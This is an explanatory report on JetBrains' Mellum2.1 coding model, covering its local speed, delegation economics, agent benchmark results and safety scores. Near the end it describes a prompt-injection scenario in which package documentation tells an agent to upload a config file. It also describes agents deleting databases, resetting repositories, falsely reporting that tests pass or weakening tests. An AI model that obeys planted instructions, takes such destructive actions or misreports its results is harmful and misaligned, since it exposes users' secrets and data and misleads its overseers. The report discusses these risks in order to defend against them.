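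That is encouraging, but jedisct1 doesn't report how many tasks the models attempted or solved. Small error rates can matter in long tasks. If 1% of calls were malformed, an agent making 83 calls would have a 57% chance of making at least one malformed call, though it could often recover by trying again. No one appears to have published SWE-bench scores for a quantized Mellum2.1, so it's unclear whether its benchmark results carry over to the 4-bit files many people will use.

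### Speed on a developer's own machine

No one has published a measurement of Mellum2.1's speed on a laptop, and the H200 results don't predict it well, but the Jetson test allows a rough estimate. The board can read 102 GB per second, which limits a 4.68 GB model like Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to at most 22 tokens per second. Qwen reached about half that. At Q4_K_M, Mellum2.1 has to read only about 1.6 GB per token, so the same efficiency would give about 30 tokens per second on a machine with equally fast memory and enough room for the model. Having few active parameters may therefore help more on a laptop, where reading them is slow, than it did in the single-request test on an H100.

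Multi-token prediction may help less, for the same reason. llama.cpp added support for it in May 2026, and signal-ia-rouge's *llama.cpp MTP support landed* summarizes a test that a user posted on Reddit soon after. On consumer hardware, a dense Qwen model with 27 billion parameters ran 1.5 to 2.4 times faster, while a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, with 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, ran only 1.24 to 1.40 times faster. Mellum2.1 is more like the second model, whose speedup is close to the limit of 1.33 calculated above for a machine that spends all its time reading parameters.

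Faster generation also doesn't reduce the time a computer spends processing its input. bayesiansapien's *MTP support merged into llama.cpp* (2026) reports a five-turn chat with about 28,500 tokens of context on AMD's Strix Halo chip. Multi-token prediction raised the dense Qwen model's generation speed from 7.6 to 18.0 tokens per second, but the time for the whole chat fell only 22%, from 259 seconds to 201. If nothing else changed, generation took only about 100 of the 259 seconds before the speedup. A coding agent that reads long files and writes short edits would save an even smaller share of its time.

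## How small models do as workers inside coding agents

JetBrains argues for using Mellum2.1 as a worker because many of an agent's steps are frequent and limited in scope, and a small model can do them faster and more cheaply than a frontier model. In June, JetBrains proposed giving Mellum2 subtasks such as planning, validation and preparing context, so that an agent would call larger models less often. The company also argues that a model on the customer's own hardware keeps code private.

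It isn't clear how much of an agent's work is simple enough for a small model. AlternativeTo reports that JetBrains believes small fixes, commands and questions about code make up much of a coding agent's daily work, but the report gives no figure. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues describe public data on everyday use as largely absent, and they released records of about 4,300 real sessions to help fill the gap. Searching the repository is probably the best task to delegate. According to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), it uses a substantial share of an agent's tool calls and tokens, and much of what it returns is irrelevant.

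### Why delegation can save money

Every step a large model takes requires it to process the whole session record again. If each step adds *k* tokens, a session of *n* steps processes this many in total:

$$k \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Suppose a frontier model takes 60 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to a record that it rereads at every step. It processes 1.83 million tokens in total. Suppose instead that it hands 40 of those steps to four sub-agents, which take ten steps each and return short reports. The main model takes its own 20 steps plus four more to assign the work, and processes 300,000 tokens. Each sub-agent starts with an empty record, so the four together process 220,000.

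Most of this saving comes from using sub-agents. If they ran on the same frontier model, the total would still fall by 72%, to 520,000 tokens. A worker that costs 3% as much per token would reduce the bill further, to the equivalent of about 307,000 frontier tokens. The savings in money would be smaller, because suppliers usually charge less for cached text.

*Delegent* (2026) tests this arrangement with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The instructions say that the cheapest plan is the one in which the frontier model takes the fewest steps itself. It should delegate investigation (finding the relevant code, explaining how it works and writing a short script that reproduces the bug). It should also delegate running the tests, and the sub-agent should report only failures. The frontier model makes all code changes itself.

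The paper's subtitle claims lower cost without a loss of performance. One of the paper's workers was Qwen3.8-27B, and one of its tasks came from DeepSWE, the benchmark on which Mohsin and colleagues' small agent solved nothing. Delegation lets a small model contribute to tasks that may be too hard for it to complete alone. But a result with a 27-billion-parameter worker doesn't show that Mellum2.1, which has 12 billion parameters, would be good enough.

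Delegation can also make an agent more expensive. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that delegated to sub-agents, with both building whole programs from specifications. On randomly drawn tasks, using parallel sub-agents cost up to 3.8 times as much as using the single agent and scored only about 1 to 5 percentage points higher on hidden tests. Some tasks came with a working copy of the program to be rebuilt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent got most of the same gain at a fraction of the cost when given a one-sentence instruction to try out that copy first.

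The study is about delegation in general. Cheaper workers would have cost less but probably wouldn't have increased the gain. Sub-agents that start with empty records may also have to read files that another agent has already read, and the 60-step example doesn't include this extra reading.

### How a worker's mistake spreads

The main objection to cheap workers is that their errors carry over into the expensive model's work. Suppose the online shop calculates delivery charges in two places, once for its website and once for its phone app. A sub-agent finds and reports only the website's calculation. The main model corrects that line and the website's test passes, but customers using the app still pay for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros.

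A larger model could make the same mistake. But if the main model had run the search itself, the second function might have appeared in the results, and the model could have found it there later. The short report saves money by leaving out most of what the worker read, but the main model can't easily check whether the report omits something important.

A delegated test run is easier to check than a delegated explanation of how a module works. The worker can return the test program's own output, but the main model has to trust an explanation or read the module itself. *Delegent*'s instructions call for delegating both kinds of work.

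It can also be hard to tell in advance which steps are difficult, because the same request can be easy in one codebase and hard in another. For example, "Find where the delivery charge is calculated" could take one search, or it could involve a database setting that overrides the code.

### JetBrains' study of models inside Junie

In a 2026 study, JetBrains compared the costs and failures of larger models inside its coding agent, Junie. The study did not include Mellum2.1, and each model worked on whole tasks rather than delegated steps. The main comparison used 523 tasks from four sets of benchmark problems. Tests determined whether each task was solved. Software used the logs to measure behavior such as running time, token use and repeated commands, and language models judged whether the agent had found the cause of the problem, fixed it completely and checked the result.

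Claude Opus 4.7 solved 267 tasks (51.1%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 254 (48.6%). Both solved 214 tasks, both failed 216, and only one of the two solved each of the remaining 93. Opus's lead of 13 tasks is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

JetBrains also compared four models on the 522 tasks that all four attempted. GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% and cost about the same per run as Opus. Qwen 3.6 27B solved 38.9% at 3% of GPT-5.5's cost per run. Dividing cost by success rate puts Qwen's cost per solved task at about 4% of GPT-5.5's. That is a very good price if someone can cheaply identify the 61% of Qwen's runs that failed.

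A lower price per step doesn't always lower the price of the whole task by the same proportion. On one private benchmark where Opus and Gemini solved the same number of tasks, Opus averaged 184 steps and $2.79 per run, while Gemini averaged 271 steps and $1.24. Each Gemini step cost about 30% as much as an Opus step, but a whole run cost 44% as much because Gemini took more steps.

In one task that both models solved, each first opened a relevant file at step 15. Opus finished after 53 steps and changed only the file that the reference solution changed. Gemini took 192 steps and also edited four other files, so a developer would have much more to review.

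### Where the failed runs went wrong

On the 216 tasks that neither model solved, the judges concluded that each model had at least partly identified the cause more than 85% of the time. On one task, both recognized that a text exceeded a token limit, but they cut it short when they should have split it into pieces. On another, both corrected a download setting in one part of the code but missed the same fault in a related part.

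If strong models usually find the right code, giving the search to a cheaper model risks weakening a step they already do well. Qwen was the weakest of the four at identifying the cause. A small worker might be more useful after the main model has written its repair, when it could search for other places with the same fault and run the tests.

Opus ran no executable check in 123 of its 523 runs. It solved 55% of those tasks, compared with 50% of the tasks where it ran one. It probably skipped checks more often on easy tasks, so the figures don't show how many failures a cheap worker could have prevented by doing more testing. GPT-5.5 always ran a check and scored less than half a point higher than Opus.

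The judges' findings are less reliable than the test results. JetBrains warns that the judges relied heavily on a single reference solution for each task and may have marked down valid alternatives. It also limits its conclusions to the version of Junie it tested.

### Trying the cheap model first

A company could also give the small model the whole task and call the large one only if the small one fails. *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (2025) compares this method, called a cascade, with others, including routing, in which the system chooses a model for each task, and planning, in which a strong model writes a plan for a weak one to carry out.

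The Junie results give a rough idea of what a cascade could save. If Qwen attempted every task and GPT-5.5 redid the failures, the pair would solve at least as many tasks as GPT-5.5 alone, at 64% of the cost (3% for Qwen plus 61% for GPT-5.5). The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the tasks Qwen fails are likely to be harder and more expensive than average.

This calculation assumes that the system recognizes every failure. The benchmark has hidden tests for that, but a developer fixing a new bug doesn't have them. If the system accepted everything Qwen produced, the success rate would stay at 38.9%.

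*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) uses simulated combinations of models to study cascades with a timeout. A time limit is useful when a small model keeps repeating steps without making progress. It doesn't help when the model quickly produces a plausible but incomplete repair, which was a common failure in the Junie study.

Routing has a similar problem. A perfect router between Opus and Gemini would have solved 307 of the 523 tasks (58.7%), because each model solved some that the other missed, but it would have had to know beforehand which model would succeed on each task.

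### A break-even example

Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how often the worker fails and how soon someone notices. Suppose a frontier model can do a step itself for 10 cents and always gets it right. Delegating the step costs 2.3 cents: 0.3 cents for the worker and 2 cents for the frontier model to write the request and check the report. If the frontier model notices a failure immediately, it spends 12 cents cleaning up and doing the step itself. If it misses the failure, it builds on the mistake and later has to redo several steps, which costs 60 cents.

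All these prices are invented. If *f* is the worker's failure rate and *m* the share of failures that the main model misses at first, the average cost in cents of delegating is:

$$2.3 + f\,\big(12(1-m) + 60m\big)$$

Delegation saves money as long as this is less than 10. The highest failure rate at which it breaks even is therefore:

| Share of failures missed at first | Break-even failure rate |
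|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 21% |
| All | 13% |

A worker that fails half the time is still worth using if the main model can easily spot every failure, as it might when the worker writes a script to reproduce a bug. The worker has to be right much more often when it explains unfamiliar code, because the main model could miss most of its mistakes.

The worker's price hardly matters here. If a quarter of failures go unnoticed, making the worker free raises the break-even failure rate only from 32% to 33%. Under the same assumption, each failure costs 24 cents on average, so a better worker is worth an extra 0.7 cents if it lowers the failure rate by three percentage points.

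That is a problem for Mellum2.1, because it competes with somewhat larger open models as well as frontier ones. A company with enough memory to run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could probably get a more reliable worker. Mellum2.1's advantage is greatest where memory is limited, or where a server handles so many requests that throughput becomes the main expense.

The same calculation applies to time as well as money. A fast worker saves a developer time on each successful step, but a missed error can waste more time than many successful steps save.

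### What stays private

IT之家 summarizes JetBrains' privacy argument as keeping code and data in-house. The argument is strongest when the entire agent runs locally, because the model then processes the developer's request, the source files and the test results without sending them to a model supplier.

The agent can still send information elsewhere. It may download a package, search online documentation or run a test that contacts an outside service, and the harness may report usage data to its maker. A company that needs a guarantee against this has to block network access from the sandbox and check the harness's settings.

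Much less stays private when a hosted frontier model directs the work. In *Delegent*, that model writes the code changes, so it has to see the code it is changing. It also receives the workers' reports. In the shop example, a local sub-agent could keep hundreds of search results on the company's machine, but its report would still include the name of the function and the faulty rule. The supplier receives less code overall but still sees the parts most relevant to the task.

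This may be enough for a company that wants to limit how much code it shares, but one that forbids sharing any also needs a local model to direct the agent. The Siemens agent, for example, works under rules like this and makes no calls to outside services. Such a company could run a much larger open-weight model on its own servers, with or without Mellum2.1 as a helper. The privacy argument therefore favours open-weight models in general, and small ones only when the hardware can't run anything larger.

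An open model can run in a harness from a company that sells hosted models. ilsoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* describes running Claude Code with Flint 1.1, an open model from Recursive, so that requests run on the user's computer instead of in Anthropic's cloud. Flint has about as many active parameters as Mellum2.1 but 39.8 billion in total, and its 4-bit version takes up about 24 GB.

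Recursive trained the new version to make tool calls more reliably and reports that the model's task completion rate in Claude Code rose from 67% to 93.5%. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that malformed calls can make a small model fail many tasks. Companies considering Mellum2.1 should test it in the harness they plan to use.

Running an agent entirely on a local computer also takes patience. In k33g's *Can you "vibe code" with local models?* (2026), a developer had an agent write a complete ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by simulating light, using Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The agent succeeded, but the developer had to tune it for the model, and the computer ran very hot and took a long time.

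### Reports of actual use

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published accounts of Mellum2.1 at work in a product or an outside developer's project. The available reports concern the June model, Mellum2. *Learning Rust gently with Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct and Mini Me (Part 2)* (2026) describes how the developer k33g used Mellum2 Instruct as a tutor for the programming language Rust. To prepare for a train journey that would probably have no internet, k33g added a tool that searches a local copy of the documentation for Ratatui, a Rust library for building text-based interfaces. The agent could also run commands and edit files.

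The job suits a small model because the search tool finds relevant passages by matching words, so the model doesn't have to remember the library's details. The person learning Rust can also question an answer that looks wrong. k33g published this in October, nearly two weeks after Mellum2.1 came out, but JetBrains had not yet released the newer model's Instruct version. A month later, k33g chose the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for the ray tracer.

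## What the safety tests show

Mellum2 gave more harmful answers after reinforcement learning than before it. None of the six benchmarks in JetBrains' October comparison measures safety, so the evidence has to start with the June model. Kojic and colleagues ran three relevant tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judging the replies. All scores are percentages, and a lower score is better only in the first column:

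| Model | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Safe requests answered (XSTest) | False premises rejected (BS-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum2 Instruct before reinforcement learning | 8.4 | 78.3 | 24 |
| Mellum2 Instruct after it | 23.1 | 81.2 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning | 20.9 | 91.2 | 61 |
| Mellum2 Thinking before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 90.8 | 14 |
| Mellum2 Thinking after it | 20.6 | 89.6 | 15 |
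| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 6.6 | 97.6 | 70 |

### Harmful requests and harmless ones

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of requests that a model should refuse, such as for malware or help with harassment. Nearly all the scores are consistent with a test of 320 requests, the size of the benchmark's text-only test set. If JetBrains used that set, Mellum2 Instruct gave 27 harmful answers before reinforcement learning and 74 after it, while Mellum2 Thinking went from 39 to 66. These increases are about five and three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

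XSTest measures the opposite mistake, failing to help with safe requests that look dangerous. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Even after reinforcement learning, Mellum2 Instruct failed to help with almost one in five of the test's 250 safe requests. That could be a nuisance in a coding assistant, since programmers often kill processes and attack their own test servers.

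Mellum2 is not unusually unsafe for a small open model. Without reasoning, Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, gave harmful answers to 56.5% of the requests, and the code model Seed-Coder-8B did so for 40.0%. Reasoning had no consistent effect on the rate of harmful answers. It cut Qwen3.5-9B's rate by two thirds, but OLMo-3-7B's rate was 48.7% for the reasoning version and 14.7% for the version without reasoning.

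These rates probably understate what a determined user could get. Kojic and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one fixed reply per request, but a user can ask again and get a different one. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one answer. HarmBench is also meant for testing attacks, which reword a request to get around refusals. JetBrains gives one rate per model and names no attack, so it probably sent the requests as written.

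### Why the refusals weakened

Kojic and colleagues attribute the HarmBench result to a known tendency of preference optimization, which trains a model on judgments about which of several answers is better. But they used programmatic scoring instead of learned preferences, so this explanation doesn't quite fit their method.

A simpler possible explanation is the reward. Mellum2 had learned to refuse from examples during fine-tuning, but nothing in the later reward protected that behaviour. None of the six categories of practice tasks was about safety, and every task had a correct answer to find, so refusing would have earned nothing. JetBrains had also dropped the term that keeps a model close to its starting point, and keeping it might have slowed the change.

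Kojic and colleagues describe the needless refusals on XSTest as the counterpart of the HarmBench problem. After reinforcement learning, Instruct answered 47 more harmful requests and about 7 more of the 250 safe ones, the latter within the range of chance. Thinking answered 27 more harmful requests and three fewer safe ones. Mellum2 therefore became less cautious about harmful requests, with little or no reduction in needless refusals, whereas a general increase in willingness to answer should have reduced those too. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning version did better on both tests, so small size doesn't force a trade-off between them.

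Some of the increase for Thinking could have come from finishing more answers after reinforcement learning, since an unfinished answer is less likely to be harmful. Its low mathematics scores before reinforcement learning suggest that it often failed to finish. But that earlier version answered 90.8% of XSTest's safe requests, so it can't have had much trouble finishing ordinary replies.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to weaken refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents training with verifiable rewards as a way to improve reasoning without degrading safety. That didn't hold for Mellum2, perhaps partly because its training lacked a restraint term.

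*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning aimed at safety produced safer reasoning models than fine-tuning on safety examples. One model's GPQA score barely changed after reinforcement learning, from 49.2% to 49.7%, but fell to 47.5% after fine-tuning on one of the safety datasets. The gap between the two methods is only about four of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, so the safety result is more useful. JetBrains could try something similar without building much, because its scoring system already used a language model to grade free-form answers.

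### Questions that make no sense

BS-Bench measures how often a model objects to a false premise. It is probably BullshitBench. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench as 100 questions that arrange real technical terms into plausible nonsense. The questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Almost all of JetBrains' BS-Bench scores are whole numbers, which is consistent with a 100-question test.

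Arena has three models grade each reply as a clear objection, a partial objection or an acceptance of the nonsense, and they agree about 80% of the time. JetBrains used only one of the three, GPT-5.2. A different judge might change a score by several points, but it wouldn't close the gap between 15% for Mellum2 Thinking and 70% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Qwen is the exception. The share of replies with clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across the 88 model configurations Arena tested, and most smaller or less well-known models were below 20%. Larger models tend to object somewhat more often, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, did so in only 13% of replies. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability directly.

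Kojic and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning favor compliance. Reinforcement learning can't be the main cause, since the Thinking version scored 14% before it and 15% after. The Instruct version fell by six points, but that is only about one standard error. The weakness was already there after fine-tuning, and the later tasks gave the model no practice at rejecting a question. Arena similarly suggests that reasoning makes some models worse at this because their training rewards solving whatever problem they receive. Qwen3.5-9B, however, did better with reasoning than without it.

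Programmers often give an agent a false premise without meaning to. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a shop's delivery charge by correcting a rounding error in the tax function, when that function rounds correctly. A compliant agent may edit the working code and leave the real bug alone. A better one reads the function, reports that the rounding is correct and looks for the bug elsewhere. But an agent can also run the code to check, so Mellum2.1's 15% on a chat test is weak evidence of how often it would make this mistake.

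### From Mellum2 to Mellum2.1

JetBrains named the loss of refusals as something to fix in future versions, and Mellum2.1 may include a fix. However, JetBrains lists no safety tasks among those it added for reinforcement learning, and the hidden-test reward that AlternativeTo reports for Mellum2.1 Instruct doesn't protect refusals either. Without some other protection, a much longer run could have weakened refusals further.

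Mellum2's two versions slightly support that worry. Instruct's harmful-answer rate rose by 14.7 points after 500 training steps, and Thinking's rose by 8.4 points after 100. But the two had different tasks and reply formats, and the increase was far from proportional to the number of steps. The effect may level off with more training. Repairing repositories may also disturb a model's chat behaviour less than answering short questions does, because it looks so different from chat. Or JetBrains may have added more refusal examples before or after the reinforcement learning.

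An outside tester could find out with little computing time. HarmBench and XSTest are public, and running both would take 570 replies. At 1,000 tokens per reply and 200 tokens per second, Mellum2.1 would generate them in about 48 minutes, and a second model could then judge them. JetBrains also released the versions of Mellum2 from before reinforcement learning, so the tester could first check that the same setup reproduces the known increase.

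### What a chat test misses in an agent

HarmBench tests how a model responds to harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still do damage as a coding agent when the user's request is ordinary.

One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose the online shop uses an outside package whose documentation includes an instruction for AI agents to upload the project's configuration file before running the tests. The developer asked only for a repair to the delivery charge, but the harness passes both the request and the documentation to the model as text, and the model has to follow the first without obeying the instruction planted in the second. If it writes the upload command and the harness runs it, the attacker may get the shop's passwords. Mellum2's tendency to accept false premises makes this a reasonable concern,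 but BS-Bench doesn't test for prompt injection.

An agent can also choose a destructive command when no attacker is involved. If old data is making the delivery test fail, the quickest fix may be to delete the database and create a new one, which is harmless in a disposable copy but disastrous on the shop's live system. An agent that wants to undo its own failed edit may restore the whole repository to its last saved version, erasing a morning of the developer's unsaved work. In either case, the agent would still pass hidden tests if its final code was correct.

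An agent might also falsely report success, for example by running only the delivery test and reporting that all the shop's tests pass. This is worse when Mellum2.1 is a sub-agent, because the main model may receive only the report. The harness can prevent the simplest cases by attaching the test program's own output, but that doesn't help if the agent weakened the test.

### What open weights change

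A company that downloads Mellum2.1 can test it on its own code before giving it any access. The company can then keep using the version it tested, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. The company can also record every command the agent runs without sending those records to JetBrains.

The drawback is that JetBrains can't see how people use the model, block a user who misuses it or recall the copies if someone finds a serious flaw. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Many copies don't come from JetBrains. Hugging Face lists 17 quantized versions of Mellum2 Instruct. One of them, *Mellum2-12B-A2.5B-Instruct-FP8* from voves, has an empty description page, so someone who finds the model there learns nothing about its safety results.

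Users can also retrain the model, as mamoeed did with four data-centre GPUs in *Mellum2 12B post post train*. Retraining can remove the model's refusals on purpose, or by accident, as the title of a 2024 paper indicates, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* So for an open-weight model, a HarmBench score describes what ordinary users will get from the original files, not what someone with bad intentions and a little hardware could make the model do.

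The harm such a person could do depends on the model's ability, and much stronger open models are available. JetBrains' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) states that the company has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. This matters less than it may seem because the code's safety chapter is for models that pose systemic risks, which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. Mellum2's pre-training took about 1.6 × 10²³, or a sixtieth of that, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

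### Isolation, permissions and review

The most dependable precautions work even when the model misbehaves. An agent in a sandbox with no internet connection can't upload a password file, even if it follows instructions in package documentation to do so. An agent working on a copy of the repository can't destroy the developer's only version. JetBrains' use of millions of sandboxes in training shows that isolation is practical on a large scale, but not how much harm it prevents. An agent without internet access also can't install a missing package or look up documentation online.

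Permissions can be narrower still. A sub-agent that only searches the code needs to read files, but not to change them, run programs or see the passwords for the live shop. One that repairs code needs to edit files and run tests, but can leave merging to a person. The harness should enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it, which is in doubt. The developer could instead approve each command, but someone who has to approve dozens of them for one repair may soon stop reading them.

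JetBrains tells users of its agent software that they still need to understand the code and decide what to keep, but its own research suggests this is hard. ITmedia's *AI生成コードのレビューはなぜ難しいのか* describes a study by JetBrains and Lund University, based on design workshops with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals. A reviewer usually knows a colleague's strengths and can ask about a strange line. Code from a language model comes with no such clues, and lines that were hard for the model to generate look no different from easy ones. Agents can also produce thousands of lines in minutes, so reading every line carefully is unrealistic.

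The researchers propose that reviewers start with an overview of the change, then read only the risky parts in detail. The study was about designing review tools and didn't measure whether reviewers catch more bugs this way, though the approach sounds sensible. Reviewing is easier for Mellum2.1's intended jobs, because a developer can check a one-character repair in seconds.

Code review also comes too late to prevent some of the damage. The list of changed lines would show the repaired delivery rule, but not that the agent had emptied a database or sent a file to a stranger. A developer who relies on review therefore still needs the sandbox.
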